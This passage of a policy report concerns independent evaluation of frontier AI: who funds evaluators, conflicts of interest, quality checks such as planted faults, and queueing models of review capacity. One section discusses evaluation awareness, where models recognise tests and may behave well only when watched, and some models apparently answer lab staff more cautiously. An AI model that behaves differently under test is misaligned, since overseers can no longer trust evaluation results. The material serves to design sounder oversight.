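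Competition seems likely to make reviews faster but much less likely to make research safer. Researchers and sponsors notice every delay, so a slow board loses business. Participants bear the harm of a poor review, but they do not choose the board and may never find out that it missed something.

### Who pays AI evaluators

An AI company has less need for a second opinion, because few evaluators can stop it from releasing a model. It can still shop for a favorable evaluation before the work begins by choosing an evaluator with convenient methods or offering a narrow scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this. Companies could also publish which evaluators they approached and which projects ended early.

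Donations and payments from AI companies currently fund most third-party evaluation. Epoch AI's *Support Us*, for example, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying Accenture to embed evaluators, although it acknowledged when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better.

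An evaluator can feel pressure even if its fee does not depend on its findings, because it may want the next contract. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for that rule to work easily. If an evaluator's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House Accord, they would provide an average of 17 percent each, so at least one would exceed 15 percent. The evaluator would need other clients, or the field would need a more lenient rule.

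Brundage and colleagues discuss several other ways to pay. The weaknesses in the table are partly inferences from how each would work.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Quick to arrange | The evaluator may want to keep the client |
| All frontier companies, through a levy or pooled fund | No single company controls an evaluator's income | Companies may influence the fund |
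| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harms they do not cover |
| Business customers | They want accurate results | They may pay only for their own concerns |
| Governments | No sales depend on the result | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Donors | Evaluators can refuse company money | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may own AI shares |

A levy could be small relative to the sums already committed. The 160 reviews in the middle case would take 80 person-years, or 160 technical staff if they spent half their time on reviews. At AISI's cost of about $860,000 per technical employee, employing them would cost about $138 million a year, or $23 million for each of the six companies.

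Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would convene its members to start. That could raise money quickly, but the Forum represents developers, so it should not also decide who evaluates them.

Under an assignment system, an independent body or regulator would match evaluators with companies. A company could object for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or a security problem. Assignment would remove most opportunities for shopping if there were enough evaluators. If a risk area has only two qualified evaluators, a company that can reject one has in effect chosen the other.

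Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. For reviews required by law or agreement, it seems best to fund them through a levy and have reviewers assigned independently, so that the company under review neither pays its reviewer directly nor chooses it. Companies could still pay for extra testing, as long as they did not present it as a substitute for the required review.

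### What refusing company money achieves

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its funding comes from foundations and other donors, with some public money from AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does use a significant amount of free computing from AI companies, in the form of tokens. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw the tokens and access, though it could not cut METR's salaries.

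This independence limits capacity, because donors have to pay for staff whom AI companies also want to hire, as Barnes explains.

Donations may also tie evaluators to the industry indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. Staff move among all three kinds of organisation. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, previously worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic group.

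Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. He compares the arrangement to evaluators of oil companies depending on money from oil investors. He does not show that a funder changed any finding, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it.

Concern about indirect ties is reasonable, but banning them all would exclude much of a very small field. Disclosure and a wider mix of funders would exclude fewer evaluators. METR has also shown some independence by publicly challenging Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

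### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Personal ties can create conflicts of interest even when no money is involved. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

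METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that many METR staff might have to withdraw under a similar rule.

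AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former company employees are well suited to judging models. Both points are true and help explain why conflicts of interest are common, but those conflicts can still do harm.

A broader restriction on former employees reduces auditing capacity more. If they were barred only from leading audits of their old company, they could still lead audits of the other five Accord companies, but a rule covering all frontier companies would exclude them from leading audits of all six. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's leadership.

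Embedding creates new ties even for evaluators who arrive with none. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks, enjoy themselves and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards shares this worry. University ethics boards have long faced the same problem, because members may be judging their colleagues' work. One of the main arguments for independent boards in 1998 was that their members would be detached from the researchers they reviewed.

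Evaluators now have stronger publication rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that confidentiality agreements in METR's early pilots with AI companies gave it no right to disclose its findings to outsiders. Anthropic now says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Amodei has said the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Edwards remains wary because she expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. His position is hard to reconcile with security, since publishing some details could help attackers. But a right to publish protects only evaluators who want to criticise the company, and friendly relations may make them less willing to do so long before anyone drafts a report.

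There is no direct evidence yet on whether embedded AI evaluators become more lenient, because the arrangements are only weeks old. Evaluators could guard against leniency by having a colleague outside the company check the evidence and by rotating the people who work inside it. One-year postings seem a reasonable starting point. If a newcomer needs two months to learn a company's systems, learning would take up a sixth of a one-year posting, compared with a third of a six-month one.

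### Would minimum conditions shrink the supply?

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Some would disqualify evaluators, while others would mainly add work or restrict the contracts companies can offer.

| Condition | Likely effect on supply |
|---|---|
| Independence from the company, with full editorial control | Excludes firms that the company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with it |
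| Several evaluators with different expertise | Excludes nobody but needs many more people |
| Openness about methods, access, terms and findings | Excludes few evaluators but rules out some current contracts |
| Protection from retaliation | Could bring in evaluators who fear lawsuits or lost funding |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | May exclude small groups that cannot meet the security demands |

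The independence condition allows a company to pay its evaluators, but bars payment that depends on the findings and other significant business between the two. Large consultancies are the most likely to fail this condition, because they may also sell services to AI companies or help them reach customers. Specialists could fail too, as Apollo Research might if a frontier company became a major customer for its monitoring product, Watcher. Excluding an evaluator only from evaluating companies with which it has such business would preserve more capacity than excluding it altogether.

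The demand for several evaluators would probably strain supply the most. If each of the six Accord companies hosted one team in each of four risk areas, the field would need 24 teams. At six people each, the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, that would take 144 people, about half the number the field is thought to employ. Smaller teams or shorter visits would reduce the number, but each company would get less scrutiny.

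Some existing contracts fall short on openness. Transluce, for example, cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models, whereas the Forum would allow only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Those reasons are broad enough that Anthropic could probably defend at least some of its redactions in METR's acceleration study as protecting intellectual property.

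Protection from retaliation is the condition most likely to increase the supply of evaluations, since fear of lawsuits can deter evaluators from risky work. The Forum also wants funding that continues after an unflattering report. That funding could come from a levy, but not from a contract that the company can decline to renew.

Employee-level access requires vetting and strong security, which small university teams may struggle to provide. They could contribute without storing the company's secrets by working on its equipment or joining a larger evaluator's team.

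The letter's signatories include leaders of Transluce and FAR.AI and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. Their organisations could gain work if strict conditions excluded commercial rivals. This is a reason to have someone other than the evaluators decide who meets the conditions, though not a reason to reject them.

A planner could adopt the conditions in stages. The bans on company ownership and on payment that depends on findings should apply immediately, because they exclude few good evaluators and address obvious conflicts. Protection from retaliation should also come early because it may attract more evaluators. The requirement for a separate team for every risk area at every company should wait until the field has enough people to staff those teams.

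## How to tell whether reviews are any good

An evaluator can be independent, well funded and free to publish, and still miss a dangerous fault. A planner therefore has to check the quality of reviews as well as their number. Since 1998, federal reports have urged US regulators to do the same for ethics boards, with little result.

In 2023 GAO reported that the two agencies that inspect review boards had inspected few of them and had no validated measure of whether a board's review protects the people in a study.

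| | FDA | Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations it oversees | 1,042 | 1,641 |
| Routine inspections, 2010 to 2021 | 1,469 | 29 |
| Inspections of all kinds, average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |

OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year but averaged fewer than three. At that pace, it would need more than 600 years to visit every organisation once. Its officials told GAO that recent routine inspections had revealed no major systemic problems, but GAO could not tell whether that was because OHRP had done so few inspections.

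The inspections also test whether boards follow the rules, which is only part of doing the job well. The most common failings in the FDA's formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and correcting these doesn't ensure that a board discusses studies well.

Even the workload figures were unreliable. Both agencies use the number of studies a board handles to help decide whom to inspect, but one organisation with eight boards had reported the combined total for each board, so its studies were counted eight times.

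### What has changed since 2023

GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open, two of them partially addressed. The FDA has made the most progress. It calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it can manage. It also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years and to choose among the rest by risk. An overseer of AI evaluators could likewise check the busiest ones first.

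The government began work on measuring the quality of reviews, then cut most of the staff working on it. In October 2023, SACHRP, a committee of volunteer experts that advised the health department, responded to GAO with a list of possible standards (SACHRP, 2023). The government disbanded the committee in spring 2025 and cut OHRP to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full staffing, according to Public Citizen. The committee's recent work had included guidance on the use of AI in research on people (Holland & Knight, 2025). OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job that July after six months (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*).

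OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists three active compliance cases for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, all responses to allegations. In the same quarter of fiscal 2019, OHRP had 17 cases, including routine ones.

### Why boards measure speed

Nine of the 11 boards GAO questioned collected data on their own performance. Most of the data covered the number of reviews, turnaround time, customer satisfaction or compliance with rules. Three boards tracked unexpected harm, researchers' violations or participants' complaints, and only one surveyed participants.

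Turnaround is easy to measure because every study has a submission date and a decision date, and researchers complain when the gap is long. The quality of a review is harder to measure. If a board stops a dangerous study, nobody can count the harm it prevented. If a participant does come to harm, the cause may be a careless researcher or bad luck, and a better review might have changed nothing. Serious harm is also rare enough that a small board could review studies poorly for years without any occurring.

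Regulators often rely on training and accreditation as signs of quality. SACHRP acknowledged that these are only proxies, since well-trained board members may still have too much work to review studies properly. Accreditors mostly examine policies and paperwork, and federal officials told GAO they knew of no evidence that accreditation improves a board's reviews. Accreditation for AI evaluators should therefore include a test of whether applicants can find a known fault.

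GAO suggested more direct methods, including mock protocols and peer audits of board meetings. Researchers have tried giving several reviewers the same case, and giving a reviewer a case with a planted fault. AI evaluators could adopt both of these methods.

### Giving several reviewers the same case

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same real application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these exercises and adds a third, in which a separate research team sent its trial to 12 committees without telling them it was studying their decisions. The agreement figures below are calculated from the opinions reported in the paper. A provisional opinion means the committee wanted changes or more information before deciding.

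| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a parent's bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable, after replies from the researchers | 59% |

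The committees differed even more in their reasons. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine study, and only eight of those came up at more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe turned this into a score for each committee:

consistency = points that more than half of the committees raised ÷ all the points this committee raised

The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine study, 0.35 for the sleep box study and 0.32 for the premature baby study. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

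Some of this disagreement had a clear cause. The trial in premature babies enrolled every eligible baby unless the parents opted out, and all three committees that rejected it thought this form of consent was unethical. The committees that rejected the sleep box study cited safety or the inclusion of vulnerable mothers. The minutes did not make clear why some committees rejected the herbal medicine study while others were willing to see it revised. The committees in those two exercises knew they were in an exercise and could not question the researchers, which probably led to more rejections than usual.

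Boards can also agree completely. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes 14 hospitals that received the same protocol for an improvement study. Thirteen reviewed it independently, one accepted another board's approval, and none asked for revisions. The protocol may have been sound, or all the boards may have overlooked the same flaw, so agreement is useful evidence only alongside a test with a known answer.

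For AI evaluators, the exercise could run as follows:

1. An organiser picks one version of a model and one precise question, such as whether it can complete a particular stage of a cyberattack unaided. Three evaluators get the same access, documents and deadline.
2. Each works alone and records its test set-up. OpenAI warns that the "harness", the software and environment around a model, can change how well the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes.
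3. Each submits a conclusion, a level of confidence and a list of concerns before seeing anyone else's.
4. The evaluators then exchange transcripts and rerun the tests on which they differ, using one another's set-ups.

The last step helps identify why the evaluators disagreed. If their results converge once everyone uses the same set-up, the disagreement came from using different tools. If the results still differ, the evaluators are interpreting the same evidence differently, and the field probably needs a clearer standard.

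At six person-months per review, three full reviews would take 18 person-months. Giving each evaluator the same transcripts and scores and asking only for a conclusion would take less work, perhaps half a month each. This would test their judgement but barely test their skill in drawing out a model's abilities.

The AI Evaluator Forum already asks companies to let evaluators say publicly how their conclusions differ. At OpenAI, two of the four assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, are studying deceptive behaviour, so a comparison could start with them. Each could judge the same sample of transcripts without knowing the other's verdict.

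A low consistency score should lead to a closer look at the evaluator, but it does not prove poor work. The one evaluator who raises a concern may have noticed a real problem that the others missed.

### Planting a fault

In the best-known planted case in ethics review, GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a study of a product to help women heal after surgery. Kutz (2009) described the case to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The product matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

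The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards. Two responded with questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had seen on that board.

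The third board approved it unanimously after minor edits. Its minutes described the study as "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board did not check, though a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance.

This shows that a dangerous study could be approved, but not how often that happens. The investigators chose boards with light initial paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. Even if they had chosen boards at random, one approval from three boards would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

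BioWorld reported that Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, accused GAO of committing fraud and breaking Virginia law by forging the licence. Using forged documents does mean that the test partly measured fraud detection. But Coast, which later closed, could have questioned the device's safety regardless of who had signed the form, as the other two boards did.

GAO also set up a fake ethics board that used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" The health department registered the board without checking its details, and a real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery. If governments start to register AI evaluators, they should either check the evaluators' competence or make clear that they have not.

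AI evaluators could run planted tests without any forgery. Each would agree in its contract to receive occasional planted cases but would not know which cases they were. The organiser could plant several kinds of fault:

- A model trained to hide an ability or to follow a secret instruction, like the altered models that Bloom's developers used to check their tool.
- A set of transcripts that includes a few with known misbehaviour.
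- A company safety report with an error in it, like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a negative one.
- A gap in a company's monitoring, which the company opens in a test system for the purpose.

Some cases should contain no planted fault, because otherwise an evaluator that flags every model would get a perfect score. The developer whose models the evaluator normally reviews should not choose the faults, because it could make them easy to find. A government institute could choose them instead, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities in case an altered model leaks.

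The results take time to become reliable. If an evaluator finds eight of ten planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. If it finds 24 of 30, the range narrows to 61 to 92 percent. With only a few planted cases a year, an overseer should look at several years together and treat any single miss as a reason to ask what went wrong.

### Do companies act on the findings?

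An accurate finding doesn't make anyone safer if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, offers the broadest evidence so far. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

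They count something as a response only if it is a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company must also document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The count would therefore miss a company that fixed the fault and said nothing, announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, or published a good argument that the finding was wrong.

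The 86 percent is therefore best read as a measure of how little the public can verify. The share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower, because companies have security reasons to keep some fixes quiet, and developers have fixed problems that government testers found before release. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43 percent of the total.

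The study also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

A company could report its fixes without making them public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document what it did and why, and send this to both the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then test again, including for new faults the fix might have caused. The overseer could count fixes that never become public and publish the totals without the details.

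Public reports still help, especially detailed ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that readers can better judge a company's response when they see the evidence and reasoning behind each finding. It warns against exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse results so that the public learns only that a review took place. Redactions like those in METR's reports also limit how well outsiders can judge. A count based on published findings leaves out any findings that companies kept private, which may include the worst ones.

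### When the model suspects a test

The methods so far assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well until it is in real use. Good results would then be weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test 96 percent of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then catches only about 3 percent of them, and a pass lowers the estimate only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent.

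Only the 96 percent figure in the example comes from a real test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model mistakes their tests for real use. The finding does not show that the results were worthless, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

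In Transluce's August 2026 experiment, models tended to answer supposed AI lab employees more cautiously, which is evidence that some models do change their behaviour. The models' reasoning was also longer and more critical with these users. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised who was asking. With newer ones "that's actually no longer visible", Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko. Evaluators who search the reasoning for signs of suspicion may therefore find none even if the model has changed its behaviour.

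The experiment concerned the user's identity, which is only one clue that a test is under way, and it did not show that any model was hiding something dangerous. But evaluators could use the same method routinely, by running part of each test with different supposed users and reporting how much the results change.

As another partial remedy, Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that this does not help evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling and testing seem to work best together, since samples of real use can reveal whether test results were misleading, while tests can cover dangers that have not yet occurred. Apollo Research also wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, which might contain signs that it recognized a test even if its written reasoning shows none.

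Evaluation awareness can also make measures of review quality misleading. If a model fools three evaluators in the same way, they will agree and all be wrong. Organisers of planted tests should therefore include some models trained to behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

### Access is not evidence

AI companies have promised evaluators much closer access, but more access does not necessarily make a review better. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to make the results of that access useful. As an extreme example, Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

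One way to check a review is to compare each conclusion with the test behind it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what was actually tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested a company's monitor on one product has not shown that the monitor covers every internal use of the model, even if the evaluator had full access to the building.

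Apollo Research proposes reviewing a developer's safety claims one by one, which would make this comparison easier. A useful report would list each claim, the evidence for and against it, and what the evaluator could not check. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

### A scorecard

Five measures together give a fair picture of an evaluator's work.

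| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reviewers | Share of shared cases on which two evaluators reach the same conclusion | All may miss the same fault, or the outlier may be right |
| Planted faults found | Faults found ÷ faults planted, with false alarms listed separately | Too few cases, or faults that are too easy |
| Findings acted on | Serious findings with a fix that passed a retest ÷ all serious findings | Depends on the company as well as the evaluator |
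| Later incidents missed | Incidents within a review's scope that it gave no warning of | Incidents are rare, and companies may not disclose them |
| Time taken | Days from access to final report, with waiting time shown separately | A hurried review looks efficient |

An incident counts as a miss only if the review could have caught it. Apollo Research says the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face arose too early for a final test to catch. An overseer should record an incident like that as a gap in the plan's coverage, not as a failure by whoever tested the final model. If many incidents are of this kind, the plan needs reviews at other stages, because better evaluators would not help.

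The measures should stay separate. A combined score would let an evaluator make up for missed faults with fast reports. Overloaded ethics boards similarly chose speed over thoroughness when they rushed through their agendas. A planner should compare the measures over time. If reports arrive faster while the evaluator finds fewer planted faults, it is probably reviewing less carefully.

The checks would take little of the field's capacity. Suppose that twice a year three evaluators each spend half a month judging the same evidence, and twice a year one evaluator spends six months fully reviewing a planted model without knowing it is planted. The total is 15 person-months a year, less than 2 percent of the estimated 900 the present workforce has for reviews.

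## A worked capacity plan

The same people do the reviews and the quality checks, so a planner has to fit both into one year. This example starts from the middle demand case of 160 reviews a year. Nearly all the inputs are assumptions, and anyone with better figures should replace them.

### A year's work in person-months

Of the 160 reviews, 80 are first reviews and 80 are repeats. Suppose three in ten first reviews go on to a full review after screening, three in ten go on to a short test, and the rest end at screening. Every repeat gets a short test, because overloaded reviewers tend to drop follow-up.

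| Work | Number | Person-months each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before first reviews | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Full first reviews | 24 | 6 | 144 |
| Short first tests | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Short repeat tests | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Full reviews of planted models | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Judging the same evidence | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Periodic company audits | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| Company reviews after major events | 12 | 3 | 36 |
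| All work | | | 463 |

The present workforce has an estimated 900 person-months for reviews, so this plan would use about half. Without sorting, the 160 model reviews alone would take 960 person-months, and the whole plan would take 1,155.

Even if total capacity is sufficient, there could still be a shortage in one specialism. Suppose weapons specialists again supply a tenth of the 900 person-months, or 90. They do a quarter of the screening, first reviews and repeats, which takes 67 person-months, so they would be busy 74 percent of the time.

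New laws could require more company audits. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, an Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The plan already covers these audits. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months. If each assessment were as deep as a periodic audit, the plan would need 144 more person-months, for a total of 607.

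### Why models wait for a team with time to spare

Few people can lead a full review, so suppose four teams of four people do all the full reviews and nothing else. A review that needs six person-months of work takes a team about six weeks, so each team can finish eight in a year of 48 working weeks. Together the teams can finish 32. They have 26 to do, including the two planted models, so their utilisation is 81 percent.

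Models sometimes wait for review because releases come at irregular times and some reviews run long. No model would wait if a review reached each team exactly every seven and a half weeks and always took six. In practice, a team may have nothing to do in March and three models waiting in May, and it cannot use its idle weeks to start on models that do not exist yet.

Three steps give *W*, the average wait before a review starts when there is one team. They use *S*, the average length of a review, and *ρ*, the team's utilisation.

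1. A new review waits for those ahead of it. If there are *N* of these on average, including the one under way, and each needs another *S* weeks, then W = N × S.
2. *N* also equals the number of reviews arriving per week, *λ*, times the weeks each one spends with the team, waiting and under review. So N = λ × (W + S).
3. Putting these together gives W = λ × S × (W + S). Since λ × S is the utilisation, W = ρ × (W + S), which rearranges to:

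average wait = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

For six-week reviews, the average wait is 6 weeks at 50 percent utilisation, 24 weeks at 80 percent and 54 weeks at 90 percent. Raising utilisation from 80 to 90 percent adds less than one review per team per year and makes the average wait 30 weeks longer.

The calculation assumes that releases are random and independent, and that review lengths vary a lot. It counts the review under way as needing another full six weeks because, with that much variation, a review that has already run for a month is probably a long one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general version, which multiplies the result by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where *c* is the standard deviation of review lengths divided by their average. The figures above use *c* = 1. If every review took exactly six weeks, *c* would be zero and the wait at 80 percent would fall to 12 weeks. Agreeing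 a fixed scope before each review could therefore shorten the queue without new staff.

Automation can make a queue longer. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes a person about an hour. With an AI draft it takes 51 minutes on average, but 15 percent of the drafts contain errors that checking misses and that create more work later. The AI-assisted queue is longer than the unassisted one when people working without AI are busy less than about 76 percent of the time. An evaluator that automates part of its testing should count the hours spent on results that turn out to be wrong.

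Few AI companies would hold a release for 24 weeks, so the wait would mainly delay the report. With six more weeks for the review, the report would come out 30 weeks after the request. That is longer than the six months the EU code allows between companies' own updates, so an outside review could be out of date when it is published.

A long queue may also make reviewers less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, people checking AI drafts respond to congestion by leaving more of the moderately risky ones unchecked. In one case, when riskier drafts become more common, the minimum chance of error at which a reviewer checks a draft rises from 11 to 33 percent. This is a theoretical result about a different kind of checking, but it fits what the overloaded ethics boards did in 1998.

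### One shared queue for four teams

So far each team has had its own queue. The standard formula for several teams that share one appears in Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*. With time measured in weeks, it has two parts:

P = (a^s ÷ s!) ÷ [(1 − ρ) × (sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to s − 1) + a^s ÷ s!]

average wait = P × S ÷ [s × (1 − ρ)]

*P* is the chance that a new review has to wait at all, *s* is the number of teams, and *a* is the amount of work measured in teams, which equals s × ρ. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. For four teams at 80 percent:

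- a = 4 × 0.8 = 3.2
- a⁴ ÷ 4! = 104.86 ÷ 24 = 4.37
- the sum is 1 + 3.2 + 5.12 + 5.46 = 14.78, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 2.96
- P = 4.37 ÷ (2.96 + 4.37) = 0.596
- average wait = 0.596 × 6 ÷ (4 × 0.2) = about 4.5 weeks

| Arrangement of four teams | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate queues | 80% | 24 weeks |
| Two pairs, each sharing a queue | 71% | 10.7 weeks |
| One shared queue | 60% | 4.5 weeks |

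All three rows have the same staff, number of reviews and utilisation. The wait falls because no team sits idle while a model waits for another team.

The formula works even if the four teams have different employers. Britain's research ethics committees, for example, are separate bodies that share a booking system. The Health Research Authority's *Online Booking Service* asks applicants a series of questions, identifies suitable committees and offers a meeting slot. Some kinds of study have to go to a committee flagged for that kind of research. Applicants can still pick a particular committee, but if it is heavily booked they may wait more than a month.

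An AI version could work similarly. A company would register a model and its risk area, and an intake office would assign the next free evaluator qualified for that area. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes the necessary parts: an oversight body that approves evaluators for defined categories of work, and a separately governed fund that assigns and pays them. The company and the evaluators would have to agree on contracts and security checks in advance.

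Larger pools can also run at higher utilisation. If demand for full reviews quadrupled, 14 teams sharing a queue would be 91 percent busy and the average wait would be about 3.3 weeks. Sixteen teams in four separate pools would be only 80 percent busy, but the average wait would be 4.5 weeks. A utilisation target that suits a large pool could therefore be much too high for a single team.

### When a shared queue helps less

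Specialisation is the biggest obstacle. The plan has four teams and four risk areas. If each team can work in only one area, a weapons review has to wait for the weapons team no matter who runs the intake, and the average wait goes back to 24 weeks. If two teams can each handle weapons and cyberattacks, and the other two can each handle loss of control and manipulation, the average wait falls to 10.7 weeks. Training people in a second specialism could save more time than a new booking system.

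Teams do not all have to be interchangeable, though. *Queuing with future information* (2012) discusses a model in which most capacity is assigned to separate queues and a small part serves whichever queue is longest. Even that small part shortens waits substantially. An intake office could keep one versatile team to work on the longest queue.

*To pool or not to pool in call centers* (2008) finds that pooling calls in one queue clearly helps when they are all of one type but can lengthen waits when they are of several. Simple overflow rules, in which one group takes another's calls only under certain conditions, can do better than either full pooling or none. This is a reason to keep the one-month tests separate from the six-month reviews, since a short test could otherwise wait weeks behind a long review.

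Clustered releases also reduce the benefit. If eight six-week reviews arrive on the same day and all four teams are free, four start immediately and four wait six weeks, for an average wait of three weeks. Four separate queues of two reviews each would produce the same average wait, because no team would be idle while another had a backlog. Clusters are likely in AI because companies time their releases around their competitors' and one model may need full reviews in several risk areas at once.

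The Health Research Authority's *Seasonal REC* describes an extra committee that helps Britain's research ethics service through busy periods. Its members are experienced reviewers from across the service, and it opens meeting dates only when the other committees need help. AI evaluators could keep a similar reserve of former staff and academics who have already passed the security checks.

The strongest evidence against pooling comes from an emergency department in northern California. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) uses records of about 231,000 patients from before and after a change in 2008. Under the old system, patients waited in a common queue until a bed and a doctor were free. Under the new one, part of the department assigned each patient to a particular doctor on arrival. The published version reports that lengths of stay fell by 17 percent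 and waits by 9 percent, compared with a control group. Doctors could see their own workload and managed their own beds, so they had more reason to keep patients moving.

Something similar could happen in AI evaluation, where a team that owns a case may press the company harder for missing documents. But a gain of that size would not bring the wait down to that of a shared queue. If teams with separate queues finished their reviews 17 percent sooner, their utilisation would fall to 66 percent and their average wait to about 10 weeks, more than twice the shared queue's 4.5 weeks. They would have to be about a third faster to match it.

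### What a second reviewer catches

Waiting time says nothing about whether a review finds the fault. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious fault 20 percent of the time. If two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If they tend to miss the same things, the figure is higher:

chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

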